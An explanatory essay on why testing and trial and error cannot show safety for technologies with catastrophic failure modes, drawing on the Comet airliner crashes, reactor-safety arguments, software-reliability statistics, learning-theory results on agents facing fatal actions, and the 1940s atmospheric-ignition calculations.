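# Why trial and error cannot establish safety when one failure could be catastrophic

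## What is learning safety by trial and error, and when does it stop working?

Making a technology safe by trial and error means using it, observing its failures, finding their causes and correcting them before the next use. Most familiar machines became safe this way. According to a long-standing argument, the method stops working for any technology that could do enormous and irreversible harm in a single accident, because the accident would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning and might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Nuclear engineers, biologists and, more recently, people who study advanced AI have all faced some version of this argument. It is easy to overstate, so its terms need careful definition.

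### An aircraft that taught its designers

The British de Havilland Comet became the world's first jet airliner in passenger service on 2 May 1952. It cruised so high that its cabin needed far higher pressure than the air outside, and every flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax again. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets, and a committee of engineers investigated every cause it could think of.

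The committee never found the cause. According to the British Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the public inquiry, the committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, meant to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

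This time the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped the pressure up and down to imitate flights. The cabin split at the corner of a window after 3,060 pressurisations, 1,230 of them from real flights. The cause was metal fatigue, the slow cracking of a part under repeated load, and wreckage from Elba showed the same marks. A later version of the Comet had oval windows, as airliners still do. In 1956 the British authorities also changed the rules for testing pressure cabins.

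The engineers went from failure to repair twice. They made the first repair without a diagnosis, and 21 people died before they had a diagnosis and made the second.

### What the loop needs

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, describes learning from error as trying something, observing the outcome, and trying something new to correct whatever went wrong. This method assumes more than its simple description suggests.

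One condition for learning by trial and error is that somebody sees the failure. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Harm builds up during such a delay, and if nobody knows how long the delay is, a clean record may only mean that the damage has not appeared yet.

Somebody also has to survive the failure and be able to use the lesson. The Comet's passengers died, but its makers, operators and investigators could still learn from the crashes. Investigators then have to be able to trace the failure to its cause, which the first Comet inquiry failed to do. Its engineers considered fatigue, but mainly in the wing, because they believed tests had ruled it out in the cabin.

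Knowing what caused the damage is of little use if nobody can repair it or stop it from continuing. Morone and Woodhouse's examples are a polluted aquifer, which may take centuries to recover, and the extinction of a species that a food chain depended on.

Finally, lessons from one trial apply to the next only if the two are similar enough. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that this condition explains much of the safety of modern airliners. Manufacturers have refined one basic design for almost seventy years and have adopted new materials and controls only after long military use, so lessons from old accidents still apply to new aircraft. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, departed from that design in its wings, alloys, landing gear and cruising height. It made only about 50,000 flights in twenty-seven years and had one fatal crash, which by Downer's estimate makes it roughly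 ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. One crash is too few to give a reliable rate, but Concorde's designers could probably have learned little about its new parts from decades of experience with ordinary jets.

These conditions come in degrees, and trial and error can work surprisingly well even when some of them hold only weakly. Soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists tested the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over, and orchardists quickly complied. Morone and Woodhouse had expected trial and error to do badly with pesticides, but concluded that long delays had slowed the learning without preventing it. They attributed this partly to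 luck, because the ecosystem had so far withstood pesticides better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

### Terminal failures, catastrophic failures and two kinds of test

Survival is the exception, because patience cannot make up for its absence. A failure is terminal if those who would have learned from it cannot recover or try again. The term comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which separates "terminal" risks from "endurable" ones and notes that either kind can be personal, local or global. Whether a failure is terminal therefore depends on whom we are considering. The crash off Elba was terminal for the people in the aircraft but not for aviation, which could recover and try again.

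A catastrophic failure mode is a broader category, covering any way of failing that causes very large and irreversible harm, whether or not it is terminal. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. Chemical companies and their regulators survived and could, in principle, learn from it. The objection to learning this way is moral, because no lesson about valves and storage tanks is worth thousands of lives. With a terminal failure the objection is simpler, because no one can learn from it afterwards. Arguments about dangerous technology often shift from one objection to the other, though the two need different replies.

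In a full-exposure trial the catastrophic failure could really happen, while a contained test is designed to keep the worst failure small through lower power, smaller scale, isolation or simulation. The Comet's water tank test was contained. If the engineers had pressurized the cabin with air, it would have burst with the force of a 500 lb bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the crack began. They used water, which hardly compresses, so the cabin split mildly and they could see the crack, repair the cabin and test it again.

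The Comet also shows how a contained test can mislead. In 1953, de Havilland pressurised a test section of the cabin about 16,000 times before it cracked, more than the 10,000 flights planned for the aircraft. Yet the two Comets lost off Elba and Naples in 1954 had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains the gap. To prove the test section's strength, de Havilland had earlier taken it to twice its working pressure, well beyond what the rules required. That overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in any Comet in service. The 1956 rules therefore required a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

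### Häfele on reactors

The classic statement of the argument in engineering is *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973) by Wolf Häfele, a West German physicist who had helped to lead his country's nuclear energy programmes. The paper starts from the fact that any safety device can fail. Engineers can add a second device in case the first fails, and a third in case the second does, making the probability of an accident as small as they like but never zero. The risk that remains after every safety measure is called the residual risk.

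Häfele thought something always remains because nobody can completely measure the state and surroundings of a particular pump or control rod, not because physicists were missing a law of nature. Newton's law covers every falling apple, but to predict the fall of one particular apple, somebody must measure where it started and how it was moving. Engineers have traditionally dealt with this kind of ignorance by trial and error: they build the machine, see what they overlooked, and build a better one. Häfele ruled that out for reactors because the consequences would reach too far: "It is not acceptable to learn reactor safety by trial and error." He wrote that every country is too small for such a method, and that eventually the globe is too.

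Engineers can test a reactor's parts instead of the whole plant, and Häfele described how they examine the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps as separate problems. But to infer from these tests that the plant is safe, they must assume that they know how the parts will interact. They can check that assumption by testing larger and larger assemblies, but the larger the assembly, the more the outcome depends on the peculiarities of that one assembly on that one day. A truly full-scale test, which Häfele suggested calling a "happening", shows only that a given device worked at a particular time and place.

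Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality" for this situation, in which experiments can never settle arguments about risk. Below the level of the residual risk, one side can always describe another accident, the other can always call it too improbable to matter, and no acceptable trial will settle the dispute. He thought this explained why public debate about reactors seemed strange and unreal, and he expected the same trouble over climate, ecosystems and nuclear war. He hoped that formal licensing, in which opponents argue a case through several rounds, could partly substitute for the missing trials.

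The historian Maël Goumri, in *Making the accident hypothetical*, reads hypotheticality more critically, as a way to play down the risk so that the nuclear industry could flourish. This reading has some support, since Häfele promoted nuclear power and wrote that many of its opponents' statements were wrong and even harmful. But hypotheticality does not favour his side, because if experience cannot settle the argument, it also cannot show that the risk of a disaster is negligible.

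Häfele's claim is also about what people may do. He said that nobody should agree in advance to accept the harm of a reactor accident in order to learn from it. Such accidents do still teach people about safety. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, as Downer recounts, investigators found that the plant's safety assessments had rested on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could fail together.

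### Bostrom on existential risks

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made the stronger claim about a smaller class of cases, which he called existential risks. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The candidates include nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence. He wrote that with all such risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable. He argued that people must instead anticipate new threats, take decisive preventive action and accept its moral and economic costs.

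Bostrom also argued that people learned to handle dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these happened repeatedly, and that our habits of mind, institutions and moral norms grew out of that experience. Humanity has no such experience of its own extinction and could not have any, because only a species that has avoided extinction can look back over its record. This is a selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only survivors can observe it.

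A footnote in the same article qualifies the claim somewhat, since smaller meteors do strike the Earth and help in estimating the chance of a species-destroying impact. People may therefore be able to learn about a terminal failure from milder, similar events, although Bostrom thought that most of the serious existential risks had no precedent of any kind. How much people can learn depends on how closely the milder events resemble the terminal failure.

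Bostrom's statement is close to a point of logic, but it applies only where the failure would be terminal for humanity. Häfele's applies to many more technologies and depends on a judgement that some failures would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of learning.

### The argument in steps

Put together, and stated so that a reader can see where to attack it, the argument runs as follows.

1. The technology has a catastrophic failure mode.
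2. The people deciding about it will accept only a very small chance of that failure. Their ceiling, per use or per year, is the tolerable failure rate.
3. Proof needs too many trials. To show from a record of use alone that the failure is rare enough, they would need more failure-free trials than they can run.
4. The test can be the disaster. Every full-exposure trial is itself an occasion on which the failure could happen.
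5. A contained test may not carry over. Whatever keeps the test safe also makes it different from dangerous use, and the difference may be the one that matters.
6. Therefore testing alone cannot establish, before people come to depend on the technology, that it is safe enough.

Each of premises 3, 4 and 5 can hold without the others. Demonstrating safety can take too many trials even when a failed test hurts nobody. Aviation regulators commonly want critical aircraft systems to average a billion hours between failures, and Downer notes that a single test system would have to run without fault for over 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not nearly enough. The danger of testing, by contrast, is present from the first trial. The two problems also make each other worse, because a programme of trials long enough to have a good chance of revealing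 a one-in-a-thousand disaster has the same chance of causing it. Contained tests are the obvious way to avoid both problems, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5.

Several of these premises, including the first, are empirical and may turn out to be false for a given technology. In the mid-1970s, for example, people feared that splicing genes between organisms would create new epidemics, but by 1988 Morone and Woodhouse could report thousands of experiments without any known health problem. The second premise is a value judgement. The third depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how many trials are available. Airlines fly so many nearly identical aircraft that their service record eventually provides a test of the predicted reliability, while reactors are too few and too varied for that. The fourth follows from the definition of a full-exposure trial, though the size of the danger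 is an empirical question. Whether the results of a contained test carry over is also empirical, and must be settled separately for each test.

The conclusion applies only to testing alone, in which people run the technology, or a safe stand-in for it, and count the failures. Experiments can also measure the strength of a material, reveal a mechanism, or refute a claim of safety with a single result. After the cabin failed in the tank, the Farnborough engineers fixed strain gauges near the corners of its windows. The inquiry for the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation concluded that the stress there had probably exceeded 40,000 pounds per square inch, significantly more than the designers had believed. Given what metallurgists already knew about the alloy, that was enough to explain why the cabin had failed so early.

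## How much can trials prove when one failure is too many?

Counting failures is the simplest way to test a machine, because the tester doesn't need to know how the machine works. The method has strict limits that follow from basic probability and apply to reactors, software and learning programs.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every run, and that no run affects any other. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Now suppose that engineers run it n times and see no failure. The value of p could still be almost anything, but if p is large they have been very lucky. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves the equation

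(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is about e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. That upper limit is about 3 in 100 after a hundred clean runs and about 3 in 1,000 after a thousand.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers need to see about 4,600 demands without a failure. For once in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and they ran a test of that size after the plant had received its licence.

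The percentage describes the test method, under which a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass less than one time in twenty. A system that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

Suppose the tolerable failure rate is one in a million. By the rule of three, engineers need about three million runs without a failure to show that a system meets this standard. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million just meets it, but will fail three times on average over that many runs. The chance that it never fails is e^(−3), or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of failing during the test. In a full-exposure trial, that failure would be the disaster itself, whereas on a test bench it would only lead the engineers to reject a sound design or start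 a longer test.

Better systems run a smaller risk, but the risk falls slowly:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in three million runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 26% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.3% |

To have even a 97% chance of completing the test without a failure, the system must be a hundred times safer than the test can show.

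A test's power is the chance that it exposes a bad system. If the system fails with probability p on each run, the power of n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance of at least one failure. In a full-exposure trial that failure is the catastrophe, so the test's power equals the chance of disaster, and running fewer trials lowers both equally. Engineers can make detection more likely than disaster only by watching for something milder, such as a crack or a near miss. If a failure would leave no survivors, anyone who can read the record will find no failures in it.

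If a product's makers can live with occasional failures, a few million trials add little to the danger, since people will use the product millions of times anyway. But suppose that people plan to use a technology N times in all, and will accept at most a 1% chance that it ever causes a catastrophe. The tolerable failure rate per use is then about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, testers would need 300N trials without a failure to show that the rate is no higher, which is 300 times the number of planned uses. If people accepted a 10% chance of catastrophe, testers would still need 30 times as many trials as planned uses.

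### A million years on the test bench

Aviation sets some of the strictest reliability targets. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley centre considered a flight computer with a permitted failure chance of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. (Downer's figure of 114,000 years is a tenth of this because it assumes a billion hours between failures.) Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the computer met the target would take a failure-free test three times as long as the average wait.

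When a program fails a test, engineers find the bug, repair it and test again, and the failure rate usually drops. Perhaps they could extrapolate this trend to predict the final failure rate without waiting for the last failures to appear. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

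That is rapid progress, but a computer that handles ten inputs a second has to fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion to meet the target. If the trend continued until the program met the target, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Later repairs are so slow, according to Littlewood, because bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain are harder to find and less worth finding. About a third of the faults IBM recorded in its large systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

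He also had a more serious objection, which applies even to modest targets. A bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be. Nothing in the earlier record rules this out for the latest repair. His cautious solution was to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the time it had run without failure since the last repair. This is a major drawback for trial and error, because every correction resets the count to zero.

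Another hope is redundancy, the second and third devices that Häfele imagined engineers adding. Suppose that three teams separately write versions of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. Testers could measure the individual failure rates and multiply them.

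But Butler and Finelli point out that the multiplication depends entirely on independence, which nobody can confirm at such low failure rates without the same impossibly long test. They imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. In an experiment where joint failures were common enough to observe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that an input one team's program gets wrong is probably a hard one, so the other teams' programs are more likely to fail on it too.

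Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result in 1993. They showed that if one starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, one can give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore evidence about roughly the next year, but provides little evidence about the next thirty.

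These limits apply to what people can know about a system before they rely on it, and the system itself may still be excellent. Littlewood noted that recent airliners had performed in service as their makers had claimed they would, although equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight.

### When the numbers are within reach

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. What has to be small is the chance of failure per hour, and a system that has to respond only once a day has few chances to fail. If testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, they can compress centuries of such service into a short test:

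| How often the system must respond | Expected test time at 0.1 seconds per test |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| once a minute | 1,900 years |
| once an hour | 32 years |
| once a day | 1.3 years |
| once a month | 16 days |

They did not expect this to help much. A flight computer has to respond about ten times a second, and slow systems usually take longer to run each case. Someone also has to check every answer. Even if a system responded once a minute and testers could run it a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug in the six programs would take between 19 and 66 years.

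Computers have become much faster since then, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful about small programs. His team at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control program already in service, running 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. If none failed, that would support a claim, at 99% confidence, that the program fails less than once in a million cases. If the program took only three small whole numbers and three yes-or-no settings as input, the same machine could try every possible combination within a day, which would make statistics unnecessary.

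So the number of trials is not always an obstacle. But these are contained tests, and their value depends on how closely they resemble real use. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions for applying figures like the rule of three. The runs must be independent, the chance of failure must stay constant, and the testers must notice every failure. The inputs must also arrive with the same frequencies in future use as in the test, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that similar frequencies are not enough.

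Even a small difference in how software is used can matter. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's records leave the mode out because nobody thinks of it as ordinary operation. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see the software fail repeatedly, even though it has no recorded failures and the customer's pattern of use is almost identical to earlier use. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

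### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the record of trials as evidence, but engineers normally also know who wrote the program, how simple it is, and what earlier inspections found. They can combine this knowledge with the trials by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. They start with a prior, a statement of how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and runs without a failure then make the lower rates more probable.

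Choosing a prior is difficult because few experts have ever been able to check their guesses about one-in-a-million failures. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, present a method that requires the assessor to state only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The calculation then uses worst-case assumptions for the rest of the prior.

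Suppose that the assessor is 90% sure that there is no fault, and that the system then completes 1,000 clean runs. If there is a fault, call its chance of causing a failure on any run q. The chance that the next run fails is

0.1 × q × (1 − q)^1000 ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000]

The top line is the chance that the fault exists, stays hidden for 1,000 runs and then strikes. The bottom line is the total chance of seeing 1,000 clean runs, with or without a fault. Nobody knows q, so the cautious choice is the value that gives the worst result, which is about 1 in 960. A fault with a much larger q would almost certainly have shown itself already, and one with a much smaller q would hardly ever strike. The top line is then about 0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.354, or 0.0000368, and the bottom line is about 0.935. Dividing them gives 0.0000393, or roughly 4 in 100,000. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading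 belief over many values of q cannot give a worse result than putting it all on the single worst value.

An assessor who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next run at about 1 in 1,000, about 25 times higher than the assessor with the 90% prior would. That assessor would need about a million clean runs to bring the chance down to one in a million, while the one with the 90% prior would need only about 39,000.

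However, the gain is largest for the near future. The worst-case chance of getting through the next 1,000 runs without failure is about 97%, but over a very long period it drops back to the assessor's initial 90%, because a fault rare enough to go unseen in the trials can still cause a failure eventually. Even a million clean runs give no protection against such a fault. If people mean to use a technology indefinitely and its failure would be terminal, the case for its safety depends almost entirely on the assessor's prior confidence.

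The trials themselves are also dangerous. An assessor who is 90% sure that there is no fault is 10% sure that there is one, and a bad fault would almost certainly cause a failure within the 1,000 runs. A full-exposure trial therefore means accepting up to a 10% chance of catastrophe. To keep this chance below one in a million without knowing anything about q, the assessor would need to be 99.9999% sure beforehand that no fault existed, and would then have little reason to run the test.

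The 90% therefore has to come from something other than these trials, since taking it from them would count the same evidence twice. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. A company may have built a series of similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or it may use methods of checking that are known to catch a certain share of faults. Neither source is fully reliable, because even an old product with a perfect record may contain a fault that has not yet appeared. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, develops the first idea, using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. A strong prior would be most useful for the first example of a new technology, but there are no earlier systems to base it on.

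A prior can be less cautious than it looks. Suppose the assessor keeps the 90% but assumes that a fault, if there is one, is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1. This looks pessimistic because it implies that a faulty system would fail about half the time. But 1,000 clean runs rule out nearly all of the high rates, so the chance of failure on the next run comes out at about 1 in 9 million. That is about 350 times lower than the worst-case answer, entirely because of the assumption about failure rates.

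Salako and Muhammad (2025) measure how much such assumptions matter in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They let the assessor say how likely the failure rate is to fall within a few broad ranges, then calculate the worst result consistent with those statements. In one comparison, an assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to support a given claim. An assessor who holds the same beliefs about three broad ranges, but will not commit to anything finer, needs between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the ranges and the claim. If there has been a failure, some choices of range leave the assessor unable to support the claim however many failure-free demands follow. Salako and Muhammad conclude that demonstrating extremely high reliability is still often infeasible, and that where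 Bayesian methods help, the prior strongly influences the answer.

The same approach can handle doubt about whether the trials were independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include the assessor's doubt in the calculation and derive cautious bounds from failure-free tests. Their method doesn't have to assume independence, which Ladkin and Littlewood regarded as essential, though Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on the result.

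In the 90% example, a single failure invalidates the whole claim, because it shows that the system has faults and the cautious assessor has no other basis for the claim. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a virtue. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, sensible people do withdraw it and look for the cause, but they cannot do this after a terminal failure.

### Two doors

So far, the tester has been separate from the system being tested. A program that learns by acting is both, because every action it takes for the first time is an experiment on the world and on itself.

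In one thought experiment, a program is in a corridor with two identical doors. One door leads to a prize that the program can collect every day from then on. The other leads to either a harmless empty room or a fatal trap. Nothing in the corridor indicates which is which.

If the bad door leads to an empty room, learning is easy. The program tries a door, loses at most one day's prize, and can use the right door from then on. Its average loss is at most a thousandth of a prize per day over 1,000 days, and a millionth over a million days. Learning theorists use the term "regret" for the gap between what a learner earned and what the best strategy would have earned. A typical guarantee is that average daily regret shrinks towards zero over time.

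If the bad door is fatal, no such guarantee is possible. After one wrong choice, the program loses the prize on every remaining day, and a program that refuses to choose also loses it every day. For any rule the program follows, there is an arrangement of the doors in which it loses, on average, at least half of all the prizes. A cleverer program does no better, because it can learn which door is fatal only by opening one.

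The usual theorems rule out this problem by assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe the common assumptions: that the effects of actions are temporary or can be undone, or that the world resets after each attempt. Without some such assumption or outside help, they write, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster".

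### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied a much less demanding standard called asymptotic optimality. To meet the strong version, an agent (a program that chooses actions and receives rewards) must eventually do as well as anything could from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so one that has fallen into a pit is still optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

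Even this requirement is too strong. The main theorem applies to any event, but the relevant case here is the agent's own destruction. In that case, the theorem states that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction.

The proof relies on showing that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some plan 50 times with poor results and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one up to that point, but where a 51st attempt leads to the highest possible reward for ever. The agent can't rule this environment out, and the standard requires it to do well there too. So it has to make the 51st attempt, and by the same reasoning every attempt after that. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, then its chance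 of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, the formula behind the rule of three, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

An agent can escape destruction only if the opportunity for it disappears. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if, after some point, it stops having recognisable opportunities to follow a plan with even a small fixed chance of destroying it. A chess program would lose nothing this way, but a person or an autopilot would lose most of the power to act, since a person can harm themselves even with a pen.

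The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose long-run value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one could reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. For these agents, the destructive event either happens or stops being regularly within reach.

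How worrying this is depends on whether anyone needs an agent to be asymptotically optimal. The theorem does not specify when the destruction would happen, and it does not apply to an agent willing to give up on some possibilities. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested the idea, so he did not meet the standard.

They show that giving up can be rational. In their example, an agent can always take a reward of 1/2, or it can try another action that gives nothing until some unknown moment, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, one try is worthwhile. After a failure at step 100, the agent should put the chance that the action will ever give a reward at only about 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the reward it would forgo. The agent therefore doesn't have to try everything, but it may miss the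 larger reward.

### Asking someone who knows

Both groups propose letting the learner consult a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor and watch. They proved that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. The proof assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers from the start, and that Mentee gives little weight to rewards beyond some limited horizon. Mentee has no protection from a reckless mentor, and the proof guarantees its long-run performance but not safety at every step.

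Plaut and colleagues studied catastrophe more directly. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding disaster in that round, and the learner's score is the product of these chances, which is the probability of avoiding disaster in every round. The learner's regret is the mentor's score minus its own. They wanted this total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. They also assumed what they call local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one.

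Their first theorem shows that even with that assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, any learner whose share of rounds spent asking for help falls toward zero can face a problem in which disaster becomes almost certain. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. A learner that seldom asks never gets advice on most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the learner makes so many that disaster becomes almost certain.

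Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem adds the condition that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations that arise are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. When they are finite, learning is possible in the absence of catastrophic risk, and the theorem proves that it is also possible when that risk is present. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, checks them against the mentor at random moments, and otherwise follows one of them. Before acting, it compares the current situation with those in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action, and it asks the mentor if none is close enough.

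The guarantee holds in the limit, which can take many rounds to approach. How many depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of rounds, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds in one dimension give a regret of about 0.01, with questions in a tenth of the rounds. In ten dimensions, the regret is still about 0.5, and the learner asks questions in about 70% of rounds. These are upper bounds, so a real learner may do better, but for complicated situations they guarantee very little within a realistic time.

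The model also compares the learner and mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not fully capture how an action can prevent better situations from arising later. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee holds when actions have this effect and the learner has only one attempt.

The mentor supplies knowledge that the learner could not safely gather for itself, much as the prior did for the software assessor. Somebody must already know how to avoid the disaster well enough to act safely almost every time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to give the task to a learning machine.

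## How have scientists judged experiments that might destroy the world?

At least twice, physicists have seriously asked whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, once before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and again before two large particle colliders opened in 2000 and 2008. The first run of each experiment would expose the whole world to any danger, and nobody had done anything like it before, so there were no earlier safe runs to count and no one who already knew how to do it safely. The physicists had to rely on theory and on evidence from similar events in nature, and they disagreed about how much reassurance was enough.

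### Setting fire to the air

In July 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley, California. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. A fission bomb would supply the enormous heat that fusion needs. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe Teller's fear that the bomb might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the heat from that reaction made the next layer of air fuse, the whole atmosphere could burn.

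Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they had wanted more experiments to be sure. Bethe was less worried. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Philip Ball in Nautilus. But when the first bomb exploded at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

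A year later, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin argued against ignition in a secret report. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the gain comes from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) when they fuse. The air loses energy when hot nuclei pass it to the surrounding electrons, which give off X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them.

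When the three did not know a number, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, and that all the energy released stays where it is and heats the air. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell quickly as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (roughly 100 billion degrees).

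A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the whole planet is at risk, but no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fragments from each fusion travel some distance before giving up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms. In a ball of that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with the escaping radiation.

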